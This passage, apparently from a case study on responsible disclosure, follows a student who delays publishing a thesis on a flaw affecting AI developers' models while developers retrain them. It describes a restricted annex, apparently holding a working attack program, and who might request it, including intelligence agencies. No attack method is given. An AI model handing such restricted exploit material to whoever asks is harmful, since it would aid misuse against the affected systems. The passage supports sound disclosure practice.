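In June the student deposits the thesis and asks for an embargo until 1 August, which the graduate school approves. Many American universities also send theses to ProQuest, a commercial database, so she sets the same embargo there. By July one developer has fixed the problem, another has not answered, and a third has asked for three more months to finish retraining its model. Because the third developer has given them a date and some evidence of progress, the student and supervisor agree to one extension, to 1 November, which brings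 the total notice to nine months. The graduate school extends the embargo but still awards the degree in the summer, so the delay does not affect her visa or next job.

The public thesis becomes available on 1 November. The student will have left by then, and her supervisor may retire or move, so the graduate school names a library staff member to take charge of the annex. The university also appoints a specialist to review requests from other researchers and to decide in two years whether the annex can be opened. A request from a company that builds summarisers should be easy to approve, but one from a foreign intelligence service would be harder. So would one from the American agency that telephoned in March, which might want the program for its own operations.
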